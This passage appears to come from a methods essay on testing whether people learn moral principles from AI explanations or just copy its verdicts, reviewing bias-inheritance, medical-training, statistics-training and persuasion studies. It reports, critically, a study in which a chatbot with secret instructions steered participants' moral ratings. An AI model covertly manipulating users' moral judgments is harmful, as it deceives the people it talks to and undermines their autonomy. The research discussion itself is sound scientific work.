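Without this group, the invented figures above are hard to interpret, because the same scores could mean that the explanations taught people a lot or very little. Suppose untrained people get 80% of match cases and 75% of conflict cases right. Then the AI's bare verdicts would have reduced accuracy on conflict cases from 75% to 50%. The explanations would have prevented that drop, but raised accuracy only 5 points above the untrained level. If untrained people instead get 60% of match cases and 45% of conflict cases right, explanations would have raised accuracy on conflict cases by 35 points, and bare verdicts by 5.

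Reversing the training removes the effect of hard stories from the gap, but it can't show whether the AI made people's judgments better or worse. The experiment still needs an untrained group for that.

### Rule learners and exemplar learners

Some people tend to learn by looking for a rule, and others by remembering examples, which psychologists call exemplars. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave 96 people five tasks that distinguish the two. In one task, participants learned which made-up words named plants and which named animals. The plant words all ended in "t" and the animal words in "k", so participants could either learn this rule or memorise the twelve words.

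Some test items worked like conflict cases. For example, "lonsint" resembles "lonsink", which was an animal in the training items, but is a plant under the rule. Of the 80 people whose results counted in this task, 20 answered like rule learners and 60 like exemplar learners.

People who answered like rule learners in one task were somewhat more likely to do so in others. In a statistical analysis, a single underlying tendency explained much of this pattern. That tendency had almost no correlation with working memory (the ability to hold several things in mind at once), so a memory test would be a poor way to identify rule learners.

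Calling this a stable trait goes a little too far. The correlations between tasks were modest, at 0.40 or below, and one of the five tasks fitted the pattern poorly. Participants also did all the tasks within 48 hours, so the study can't show whether the tendency lasts for months. Some may have stuck with the approach they used first. Others hadn't chosen to memorise. Of the 44 people who answered an extra question about the made-up words, 19 said they had looked for a rule and not found one. Herzog and Goldwater themselves prefer the term "focal orientation" and note that instructions can change people's approach.

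Even a modest tendency for rule learners to choose the AI's explanations could ruin an experiment that lets people decide whether to read them. Suppose that rule learners get 90% of conflict cases right and exemplar learners get 40%, whether or not they read the explanations. If rule learners make up 80% of the people who choose explanations and 20% of those who don't, the two groups will average 80% and 50%. These averages match the invented results from earlier, even though the explanations had no effect.

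Random assignment prevents this kind of self-selection, though small groups can still end up unbalanced. If half of all participants are rule learners and each group has 40 people, one group will have at least five more rule learners than the other about a third of the time. With the accuracies just given, a difference of five would create a gap of about 6 percentage points between the groups' accuracy on conflict cases.

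A pretest such as the task with made-up words can reduce this problem. The experimenter would identify the rule learners and exemplar learners, then randomly assign half of each group to read explanations. This would also show which group the explanations help. Rule learners might work out from the verdicts alone that consent matters. The explanations would then mainly help exemplar learners, and an average across both groups would hide this.

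The pretest may encourage people to look for rules, which could help the verdict-only control group and make explanations seem less useful. Running the pretest a few days before the training would make this less likely. Adding a few moral cases to the pretest session, on a topic other than privacy, would show how participants judge before they encounter the AI, without revealing that the study is about consent.

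### Learning a moral rule about dots

Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, found that people can learn a "moral" rule and apply it to new cases even when there is no reason behind it. Participants imagined that kidnappers held two groups of hostages and would let them save only one group. Each group appeared as a picture of a die with small figures of people inside its dots. During training, both dice held the same number of people. For some participants the correct choice was the die with fewer, more crowded dots, and for others it was the die with more dots.

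After each of 30 choices, participants learned whether they had been right, and then had to click on the correct group. Next, they made 20 choices between new pairs of dice without feedback. A control group never received feedback.

In the first experiment, with 130 people, those who learned to choose the die with fewer dots did so 94% of the time in training and 97% of the time afterwards. Those who learned the opposite rule also kept following it. The control group chose the die with more dots about two-thirds of the time, so feedback changed people's choices much more under the fewer-dots rule. Without the control group, the two rules would have looked about equally easy to teach.

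This clearly shows that imitation can pass a test on held-out cases. The number of dots is no reason to save anyone, so there was nothing moral to understand. The participants had learned which answers the experimenters called correct, and they had no reason to answer differently in the new cases.

A second experiment, with 240 people, supplied such a reason. The training was the same, but in the test one die held more people than the other. The table shows how often participants saved the larger group.

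| Training | Larger group on the die with fewer dots | Larger group on the die with more dots |
|---|---|---|
| Learned a rule that favours the larger group | 96% | 97% |
| No feedback | 89% | 85% |
| Learned a rule that favours the smaller group | 66% | 67% |

People mostly abandoned the rule when following it would lead to more deaths, as Kusev and colleagues emphasise, but they still followed it about a third of the time. They also saved the larger group about 20 percentage points less often than people who had received no feedback, so an arbitrary rule about dots, learned in 30 trials, led some people to sacrifice more hostages than they otherwise would have.

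The people who had learned the rule best were the most likely to keep following it. Among those whose rule favoured the smaller group, people who were more accurate in training saved the larger group less often (correlations of −0.63 and −0.71). Kusev and colleagues interpret these correlations as evidence that people switched to saving more lives, but the best learners seem to have been the least likely to switch.

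The participants may not have thought of the rule as moral. The word "correct" showed them what the experimenters wanted, and some may have treated the task as a puzzle about dice. Kusev and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the same rules outside morality, and that real moral rules usually have a meaning that people understand.

Conflict cases about privacy could fail in a similar way if they give learners an independent reason for the right answer. Suppose a hospital, with a patient's consent, shares her records with a doctor who needs them to save her life. Nearly everyone will call this acceptable, including people who have learned only that the AI condemns hospitals. Their answer would count as a success even though they would have based it on saving the patient's life rather than on her consent. The florist's delivery is a better test because so little is at stake.

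## Medical image training: what people keep after the AI is withdrawn, including its errors

After practising on lung scans with an AI, a medical student can read new scans alone, and a biopsy can show which of her diagnoses were right. This makes medical training a good place to study what people keep once the AI is withdrawn, which can be a real skill for some and the AI's mistakes for others.

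He, Li, Puranam and Lin ran two field experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Participants had an AI's help during training only, during the diagnostic task only, during both or during neither. Medical students seldom learn to read such scans before they specialise, so the participants should all have started with almost no skill.

Novices who use the AI during the task may diagnose well only because the AI does. To find out what training with the AI taught people, researchers have to compare novices who trained with it to novices who trained without it, and test both groups without the AI.

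Novices improved at unaided diagnosis even when the AI had given them only a location on the scan and a probability, without pointing out features, such as a ragged edge, that would explain why a spot looked like cancer. They could have gradually formed an impression of what a dangerous spot looks like by seeing each spot alongside its probability. Improvement in unaided diagnosis therefore doesn't prove that anyone understood an explanation.

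They may still have gained a real skill. Sliwa's Julie also responds to the right features without being able to name them. But a moral experiment needs a control group that sees only the AI's verdicts before anyone can credit the AI's explanations with such a gain.

Working with AI also does not always improve later unaided performance. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people solved eleven fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then attempted three more without it. They did worse on the last three than the 318 people in the control group, whose sidebar contained worked solutions they had already seen and was also removed before those problems. If only the AI group had lost its sidebar, it might have done worse simply because something had disappeared from the screen.

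### Explanations without a recommendation

People may learn more from an AI if it leaves the decision to them. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed participants pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every fact came up in three questions, with different meals each time. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

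In the first experiment, with 251 people, a simulated AI recommended a meal and explained why. People chose better with this help, but they learned no more than under minimal feedback, which told them only whether their own answer was correct. In the second experiment, 268 people had to choose before they saw the recommendation and explanation, and could then change their answers, but they didn't learn more either. In the third, with 221 people, the AI gave the explanation but no recommendation, so participants had to work out the answer themselves. They learned more than under minimal feedback, and a replication with 300 people had the same result.

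Gajos and Mamykina think that people who get a recommendation have little need to think about the explanation. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they tested the different kinds of help in separate experiments. A direct test would randomly assign people to get the explanation with or without the recommendation.

What the participants learned was also fairly simple. Someone can remember that avocados are fatty, and apply this to a new salad, without knowing why they are fatty. The moral equivalent would be to tell a learner "the patients agreed to medical research, and the clinic used their records for advertising", and let her decide whether this was wrong. She would have no verdict to copy and would have to reach one from the reason, which is one of the abilities Hills describes. But because the AI would give no verdicts, the experimenter couldn't detect copying by checking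 whether she repeats wrong ones.

### Why shared mistakes are better evidence than shared successes

He and colleagues also looked at "common errors", the mistakes that people in one group share. Teachers use the same idea to catch cheating. Two students who know the material will share many correct answers, but if they also make the same odd mistakes, one has probably copied from the other.

For example, suppose two novices read the same twenty scans and each misdiagnoses four. If their mistakes fell at random, they would share 0.8 mistakes on average (4 × 4 ÷ 20). If they share all four, something must have led both of them to make the same mistakes.

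Trainees may also share mistakes because a few scans are so deceptive that nearly everyone gets them wrong. The researcher should therefore check whether people who trained without the AI make the same mistakes, and whether the AI made them too. The second check is difficult with a good AI, because it makes few mistakes to copy. An experimenter can solve this by building a mistake into the AI.

### The AI that got one kind of sample wrong

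Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did this with an invented disease called Lindsay syndrome. Participants classified pictures of tissue, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Everyone practised their rule first, and the researchers excluded anyone who classified fewer than five of six practice samples correctly.

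Participants then classified 60 samples. Half of them saw a label from a simulated AI above each sample. The AI was right about 50 samples, but it wrongly labelled as positive all ten samples that had 40% dark cells. These errors were fairly easy to spot, and people who worked without the AI rarely made them. In the second of the three experiments, with 199 people, both groups then classified 25 new samples without help.

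In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in either order. The AI was wrong about ten of the samples it helped with. Practicing first without the AI didn't protect those who started that way from its errors. Their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37% when they began using it.

Two later studies repeated the experiment. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 medical students, who might have taken a diagnostic task more seriously. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested 243 people and moved the AI's error to samples with 60% dark cells. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

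| Experiment | With the AI | After using the AI | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |

People who had used the AI picked up its particular error. Vicente and Matute considered whether these people were instead slow to start paying attention again after relying on the AI. But inattentive people should also have misclassified the mirror-image samples, which have 60% dark cells and are about equally hard. In the 2023 experiments, people who had used the AI got only 1% or 2% of those samples wrong once it was gone.

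The average error rates hide large differences between people. In the third experiment of 2023, each person judged ten critical samples alone. If everyone who had used the AI had been equally likely to misjudge each sample, with a one-in-three chance, the standard deviation of their error rates would have been about 15 percentage points. It was actually 38, so some people probably copied the AI's error nearly every time while others hardly ever did. A moral experiment should therefore report how many learners copied the AI, as well as the average error rate.

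Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third 2023 experiment, 81% said they had detected some. In Vicente and Matute's first 2026 experiment, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, not far from the true figure of 17%. Many still followed it, so people can evidently know that an adviser is sometimes wrong without knowing when.

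### Did people learn a new rule?

The test also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule doesn't cover. People who had used the AI tended to classify these samples in the direction of its error. The medical students did so 76% of the time, compared with 39% in the control group. In the two 2023 experiments, the figures were 58% versus 43% and 74% versus 53%.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that a single change could explain all of this. A person might learn a slightly different, incorrect rule and start calling samples positive once about a third of the cells are dark, instead of half. She would then misclassify the samples with 40% dark cells, call the evenly split ones positive, and be less likely to miss a positive sample with 60%.

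They also object that the 2025 study treated every response as independent, although each student gave several. This barely weakens the main result, because the difference between 26% and 1% would be about 3.6 standard errors even if every student had given the same answer to all five critical samples. The objection is more damaging to the claim that the AI also made students slightly better at the other samples. That difference, 0% errors against 2%, comes from roughly a dozen mistakes in the control group, and one or two careless students could have made most of them.

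Vicente and colleagues think the students inferred the AI's rule from its labels alone. If so, people can learn a rule from an AI, apply it to new cases and keep using it after the AI is withdrawn, even though nobody has given them a reason for it and they have already practised a better rule. This is imitation of verdicts, though it is more sophisticated than remembering individual answers.

### Planting a moral error

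The experimenter can apply this method to the privacy example by having the AI excuse breaches of consent whenever a manager commits them. New cases about managers then become adversarial moral cases, which are designed so that anyone who copies the AI will contradict the AI's own principle.

This needs a new set of training cases. In the original set, the AI accepted everything that happened in offices, so if it accepted breaches only by office managers, a learner might conclude that the office setting makes a breach acceptable. The new set, shown in the table, has 24 cases, with each kind split evenly between hospitals and offices.

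| Who used the information | Did the owner agree? | Number of cases | AI's verdict | Verdict under the stated principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than a manager | yes | 8 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Someone other than a manager | no | 8 | wrong | wrong |
| A manager | yes | 4 | acceptable | acceptable |
| A manager | no | 4 | acceptable | wrong |

The AI follows its principle in 20 of the 24 cases (83%), matching the simulated AI's accuracy in labelling tissue samples (50 of 60). The four planted errors should come after the first few cases, as they did in most of those experiments, so that people don't dismiss the AI at once.

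Learners have to be able to notice the error. If the manager cases are too rare or subtle for anyone to notice the pattern, even a learner trying to predict the AI will expect it to condemn a manager, and her answers will match those of a learner who applies the principle.

The AI's stated principle must also not support the error. If the AI said that people may use information for purposes its owner agreed to "or that their duties require", a learner could excuse many managers by applying that principle. The AI's explanations can cause the same problem. If the AI says that a manager "needs to know what goes on in the team", it has given learners a new principle, and the verdict is no longer an error by the AI's own standards.

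A plausible but bad explanation would also make the error more persuasive. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a similar imbalance among laypeople. With AI explanations, their accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong.

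One solution is for the AI to state its principle at the start and then explain only 16 of its 24 verdicts. The eight unexplained verdicts would include the four planted errors and four sound verdicts, so participants couldn't identify the errors just by noticing which explanations were missing. Participants should also practise the principle before they see any of the AI's verdicts, as they practised the rule about cells. Then, if participants later excuse a manager, it can't be because they never knew how to apply the principle.

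### New manager cases

After the training, participants judge new stories without the AI. In one, an office manager copies colleagues' phone numbers from the emergency-contact list and invites them all to her choir's concert. Nobody agreed to this use of the list. In a second version, a clerk does the same.

A learner who applies the stated principle will say that both the clerk and the manager acted wrongly, while one who has learned to predict the AI's verdicts will condemn the clerk and excuse the manager. They would agree about every story in which the colleagues had given permission, so only their judgments of the manager's breach distinguish them.

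The clerk's version is still necessary, because learners may have become more lenient about everyone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found a similar problem in a study by Cabitza and Vicente, in which 289 medical students had to spot a hidden sign of disease. Students who got feedback after each training case later recognised 56% of the cases with the hidden sign, compared with 48% for students who had seen only the AI's advice. But the right answer in all of these cases was "positive", and the feedback group did worse on the other cases (74% against 78%), so they may just have been more inclined to say "positive".

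Some people also think that managers have special rights before they ever meet the AI. The experiment therefore needs a group that trains with the same AI without the planted errors, so that it condemns the managers too. These invented figures show how often each group excuses the two characters when nobody has agreed:

| Training | Excused the manager | Excused the clerk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
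| AI with planted errors | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
| Same AI without planted errors | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

The planted errors account for 30 of the 35 points. If the errors had only made people more lenient in general, the clerk would have benefited about as much as the manager.

To test whether explanations reduce copying, an experimenter can add a verdict-only control to each row. People who understand why consent matters should be less willing to make an exception for managers. Explanations could also increase copying, if they make the AI seem so competent that people trust its unexplained verdicts as well.

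A learner who condemns the manager may still only be obeying the sentence about consent, as Eleanor would. Planted errors make the AI's verdicts contradict its principle, so they can reveal who copies the verdicts but not who obeys the principle without understanding it.

### "What would the AI say?" and "What do you think?"

A participant who condemns the manager may have resisted the planted error or may never have noticed it. To tell these apart, the experimenter can ask participants what verdict the AI would probably give in each new case and what verdict they would give themselves.

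| What would the AI say about the manager? | What do you think? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| acceptable | wrong | She knows the AI's pattern and doesn't share it |
| acceptable | acceptable | She has adopted the AI's exception, or already believed in it |
| wrong | wrong | She didn't notice the exception |
| wrong | acceptable | She excuses managers for reasons of her own, or misread the story |

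The answers in the first row are the best evidence that a learner can predict the AI without adopting its verdicts. If most participants fall in the third row, the planted errors were too hard to notice, and the experimenter can learn very little from a low rate of copying.

It is better to collect people's own verdicts on all the cases before asking them to predict the AI's. Someone who has just written that the AI would excuse the manager has that verdict fresh in her mind, which could bring back the agreement effect that the unaided test should remove. People who give their own verdicts first may then assume that the AI agrees with them, but a small payment for each correct prediction would give them a reason to think harder. The experimenter can score these predictions because the AI's pattern is known, but there is no similar way to pay people for correct moral opinions.

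Asking both questions also suggests to participants that the answers might differ. A participant who wants to seem independent could then condemn the manager just to disagree with the AI. The question about the AI can't influence participants' own verdicts if it comes unannounced at the end, when those verdicts can no longer be changed.

### What if the learner has a point about managers?

A thoughtful learner might notice that the AI keeps excusing managers and, because it has been sensible about nearly everything, look for a good reason. She might suppose that it excuses them because they are responsible for the workplace, or because people who take a job accept that their manager will know certain things about them. She would then conclude that rank matters as well as consent. The experimenter would count this as copying, although she has thought harder about the cases than many people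 who get full marks.

In medicine, an experimenter could use facts to show that a student was wrong to agree with the AI. If an AI always calls a certain kind of spot harmless, and biopsies show that such spots are usually cancer, then a student who finds a clever reason to agree with the AI is still wrong. In the tissue experiments, anyone could check the answer by counting the cells. Moral experiments have no equivalent check, so an experimenter can show that excusing managers contradicts the AI's stated principle, but not that the principle is right and the exception is wrong. The measure should therefore count departures from the stated principle without assuming that each one is a moral mistake.

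The experimenter can still test whether the learner has a reason by changing the story so that the reason no longer applies. Suppose the learner excuses managers because they need information to run the workplace. She should then accept a manager who checks the emergency-contact list after an accident, but not one who uses it to fill seats at a concert. A learner who has only noticed that the AI excuses managers will accept both. At least some of the planted errors should therefore involve managers acting outside their jobs, because if the AI excuses only managers who are doing their jobs, a learner who also excuses the one filling concert seats has gone beyond what it taught her.

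Another approach is to give some participants an AI with an exception that nobody could defend, such as excusing any breach that happens on a Tuesday. People who adopt this exception haven't found a further moral consideration. If people adopt the exception for managers much more often than this one, part of the difference may come from learners who found the manager exception reasonable. But people may also be less likely to notice the day of the week, so the comparison should include only participants who can correctly predict the AI's verdicts. Because people who notice such a pattern may differ from those who don't, the experimenter should also report the results for all participants.

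Absurd errors can also backfire, as absurd reasons did in the experiment by Landes and colleagues. If an AI treats Tuesdays as morally relevant, it may lose its influence on people's other judgments. The exception for managers is a reasonable compromise for the main experiment because it is easy to notice and clearly contradicts the stated principle, but is not obviously ridiculous.

### Telling participants about the planted errors

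Vicente and Matute made up the disease, the tissue, the AI and its error, partly for ethical reasons. Lindsay syndrome doesn't exist, so participants who leave with a wrong idea about it can't misdiagnose anyone. Moral errors planted in an experiment could affect real people, because a participant who becomes more willing to excuse managers may well manage staff herself. Such an experiment therefore needs a careful debriefing, in which the researchers explain the deception and try to undo its effects.

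A general statement that the AI sometimes made mistakes is unlikely to be enough, since most people in the tissue experiments had noticed that and many copied the error anyway. Warnings before the training did help somewhat. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment of 2026, people who had read that AI systems can be biased misclassified 15% of the critical samples after the AI was gone, compared with 24% of those who had read no warning. The 15% was not significantly different from the 6% among people who never used the AI, but it was still more than twice as high. (For the same reason, any warning in a moral experiment's consent form should be identical for all groups.)

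The debriefing should instead show participants the four planted errors and explain that nobody had agreed in any of those cases, and that the researchers chose the verdicts to see whether people would copy them. Participants could then judge the four cases again, along with a new one. If people who saw the planted errors still excuse managers more often than the group that never saw them, the debriefing hasn't worked. The experimenter should test the debriefing in a small trial and improve it if necessary before running the full study.

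No test can settle a moral question the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, so the researchers shouldn't tell participants that managers never have special rights over information. A participant may sincerely believe that they do, and may have believed it before the experiment. The researchers can say only that the AI's verdicts were no evidence for this view, because they had written those verdicts for a different purpose.

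Researchers should tell participants at the start that some details will be withheld until the end, and should let them withdraw their answers once they learn those details. If the study includes a later test, the full debriefing has to wait until after it, so the planted error will go uncorrected until then. This is a good reason to plant errors about concert invitations rather than medical records. People who drop out halfway have also seen the errors, so the experimenter needs a way to contact and debrief them.

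## Testing again after two weeks: statistics training and chatbot conversations

A learner who has just read twenty of an AI's verdicts can judge a new case by recalling the most similar one. Two weeks later she will have forgotten most of the details, so a delayed test is a better check of whether she learned anything more general. The psychologists Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett relied on this reasoning in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991), an experiment with 231 students.

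Fong and Nisbett taught students the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample usually resembles its population more closely than a small one does. This is why a basketball player who makes nearly every shot in one game probably won't do so all season, and why a single short quiz is a poor guide to a student's ability. Some students learned the law from examples about sports and others from examples about ability testing. The researchers then tested them in both domains, either immediately or after two weeks, and compared them with untrained students.

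Over the two weeks, students' performance held up in the domain they had trained in. It fell in the other domain but stayed above that of untrained students. How well students remembered the training examples did not predict how well they reasoned.

The students' surviving advantage suggests that they had learned a rule they could apply without the examples. If they had been answering by recalling similar examples, their advantage should have faded as they forgot the examples, and those who remembered the most should have done best. A student trained on sports would also have had nothing very similar to recall when she read a problem about ability testing.

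The examples may still have helped, since performance fell in the untrained domain. Students who trained on sports may still have known the law after two weeks but no longer noticed that a problem about testing called for it. A learner could fail a moral test in the same way, by remembering that consent matters but not thinking of it when she reads a story about a gym's membership list.

### What a delay can't rule out

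A delay weakens memory for particular cases but has little effect on memory for a simple rule, even a bad one. Someone who concluded from the original privacy training that hospital uses are wrong may well still believe it after forgetting every story. The delayed test therefore still needs conflict cases. It also can't identify a learner like Eleanor, who remembers the AI's sentence about consent and follows it without seeing why consent matters.

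Fong and Nisbett's design suggests an addition to the privacy experiment. One group could train only on hospital cases and another only on office cases, with consent given in half of each. Since the setting would be the same throughout each learner's training, it couldn't predict the AI's verdicts. Two weeks later, both groups would judge new hospital and office cases. If people trained on hospital cases object more often than untrained people when an office reads its staff's mail without asking, they have applied something they learned from the hospital cases to the office.

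An unreliable memory test can make it look as if memory doesn't matter. Suppose the true correlation between remembering the stories and judging new cases well is 0.4, but half the variation in memory scores is noise. The observed correlation would then be about 0.28. In a group of 40 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the experimenter would probably conclude that memory played no part. Reporting a confidence interval would show that the data are also compatible with a substantial correlation.

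Researchers could also measure memory for the training stories separately from memory for the AI's general principle. Learners could look through a mixture of training stories and close imitations, and say which ones they had read and what the AI's verdict was. Then they could write down the principle, if they remember it. Someone who judges new cases by consent but remembers neither the stories nor the principle isn't reciting anything, and may be more like Sliwa's Julie, who responds to what matters without being able to say what it is. Both memory tests should come after the moral judgments, since the tests would remind learners of the training.

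### A chatbot that argued in both directions

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on moral judgment with a similar delay, involving 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely).

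After rating a scenario, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds they talked about the scenario, and the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by bringing up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person who did the act. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by bringing up considerations such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds they talked about a neutral question, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

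Participants rated each scenario again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated all eight once more after 14 to 16 days. These are the average ratings:

| Conversation | Before | Right after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
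| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because many participants never gave a rating low enough for the chatbot to push upward. Both shifts remained at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened, but the further change after the conversation wasn't statistically significant in either direction.

This is at most evidence of lasting persuasion. The participants rated the same eight scenarios every time, so someone who had remembered "that one isn't so bad" would produce the same result as someone who had understood a new consideration. Testing participants on a new scenario, such as a coach picking his nephew for the team, could have distinguished the two.

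There was also no principle for participants to learn. The chatbot chose its side based on each participant's rating, so it could tell one person that the manager's favouritism was worse than she thought and tell another that it was more excusable. It could also push the same person toward strictness about the manager and leniency about the teacher. Without a stated principle, an experimenter cannot say which verdict on a new case would show that a participant had learned from the chatbot.

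Another difficulty is that participants in the neutral conversations spent five minutes thinking about something other than the scenario. Thinking about an act for that long might change a person's opinion of it even if nobody argues either way. A better design would also include a chatbot that asks people to explain their rating but offers no considerations of its own.

The closest thing to a new question was how severely the person in the scenario deserved punishment. We might expect people who have come to see an act as less wrong to want less punishment for it. But after the chatbot pushed for leniency, ratings of deserved punishment didn't fall significantly, either immediately or at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality and punishment is a separate kind of judgment. Another possibility is that some participants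 changed their immorality rating without changing much else about how they saw the act.

### Regression to the mean

A chatbot that always tries to lower high ratings and raise low ones can seem to work even if it has no effect. Suppose everyone's settled opinion of a scenario is 5, but mood and attention make people equally likely to answer 4 or 6 on any given day. Suppose also that the chatbot changes no one's opinion. Two weeks later, the people who first answered 6 are again equally likely to answer 4 or 6, and so are the people who first answered 4. Both groups now average 5, so each has moved one point in the direction the chatbot was pushing.

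This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to the average when repeated. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, warn that it can mislead researchers who study conformity by having people rate things twice. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, added a control group to a standard conformity experiment and found that regression had distorted the results, but that there was also real social influence.

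Teng and colleagues' main measure doesn't solve this problem. For each scenario the chatbot discussed, they divided the change in the rating by the original rating, and counted the change as positive if it went in the direction the chatbot had argued for. For the neutral conversations, they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative. In the example above, the useless chatbot would score 0.21, because the falls from 6 and the rises from 4 both count as positive. The neutral conversations would score only 0.04, because the falls and rises mostly cancel out. The real scores at the follow-up were 0.16 and 0.03. The example exaggerates regression by treating every difference between people as chance, but it shows that a gap of this size could arise without any persuasion.

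A further analysis in the supplement tests directly for regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues divided the scenarios from the neutral conversations by whether participants had first rated them above or below 5. Right after the conversation, neither group's ratings had changed significantly, whereas the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved. This is fairly good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect. People probably remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, so little regression is likely in that time.

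The evidence about the next two weeks is weaker. Over that period, the high ratings from the neutral conversations fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression, while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They conclude that the persuasion lasted and that regression doesn't explain it. But this pattern means the two sets of ratings were getting closer. The analysis would give the same result if the chatbot lowered ratings from 7.5 to 7.0 and they stayed there, while the comparison ratings stayed at 7.5 during the session and then drifted down to 7.0. In that case, the conversation would have made no difference to the ratings after two weeks.

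To find out, the researchers would have to take scenarios with equally high first ratings and compare their total change from the first rating to the last. The shift toward strictness was about twice as large as the shift toward leniency, so regression to the mean is less likely to explain all of it, but the researchers would need to make the same comparison there.

Future experiments can avoid the problem by choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every rating, as Teng and colleagues did for ratings of exactly 5. High ratings would then regress by the same amount whichever way the chatbot pushed, so any difference between the two directions would be due to the chatbot. When the direction has to depend on the first rating, researchers can limit the comparison to ratings that started at the same level. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes such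 a method, which the researchers used because children who rated a face highly had mostly heard that other children rated it lower.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, waited longer before testing people again and had a better control group. In their experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory described it in their own words, gave their evidence, and then talked with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. The AI argued against the theory with a randomly chosen 60% of them and discussed something unrelated with the rest.

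Everyone initially rated their belief in their theory above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, so some regression to the mean was likely. But both groups were selected the same way, and in the first experiment belief fell by only about 1% in the control group, compared with 21% among people whose AI had argued with them, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. Belief didn't change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-ups after 10 days and two months.

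Dropout could make an effect look more durable than it is if people who reverted to their old beliefs were less likely to take the follow-up survey. Costello and colleagues checked this by assuming that the 14% who missed the follow-up had all fully reverted. The estimated effect was still 12.7 points.

*Science* later issued a warning about the article because the screening rules it described didn't match those used in the analysis, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset, as Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment instead of 774, and their main conclusions stayed the same. The figures given here come from the original article. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports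 that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

The first experiment also measured belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories that the conversation usually hadn't touched on. For theories a participant already believed, belief fell by 9.4 points after the AI argued against a different theory and by 3.3 points in the control group. Nobody had argued with the control group, so its fall may well be regression to the mean. The difference between the groups was still 5.3 points after two months.

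These undiscussed theories are somewhat like held-out cases. Costello and colleagues think the wider and lasting effects suggest that people had seriously considered the AI's arguments. That is reasonable, but a person who had merely become more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general would show the same changes. The best test is to ask about conspiracies that really happened, because someone who had learned to weigh evidence should still believe in those. The questionnaire included three, one of them about the tobacco industry, but they are outnumbered by the false ones. In the privacy experiment, the acceptable uses of information provide the same test.

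### How children divided prizes three weeks later

The third experiment in *The moral, or the story?* (Rottman, Zizik and colleagues, 2020) included a delayed test on a moral question, fairness, with new materials. Children aged 6 to 8 divided eight prizes between two other children, one of whom had finished 75% of a task and the other 25%. Some divided the prizes equally, and others gave more to the child who had done more. Each child then heard an argument for the principle they hadn't followed, either in a picture book or in a video of an art teacher.

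Right afterwards, 47% of the 77 children switched to the other principle. Sixty-eight returned after an average of 21 days, about as long as Utech had waited in 1971, and by then 59% had switched. The task looked different each time. For example, the two imaginary children had been stamping pictures in one test and matching tiles showing yoga poses in the last.

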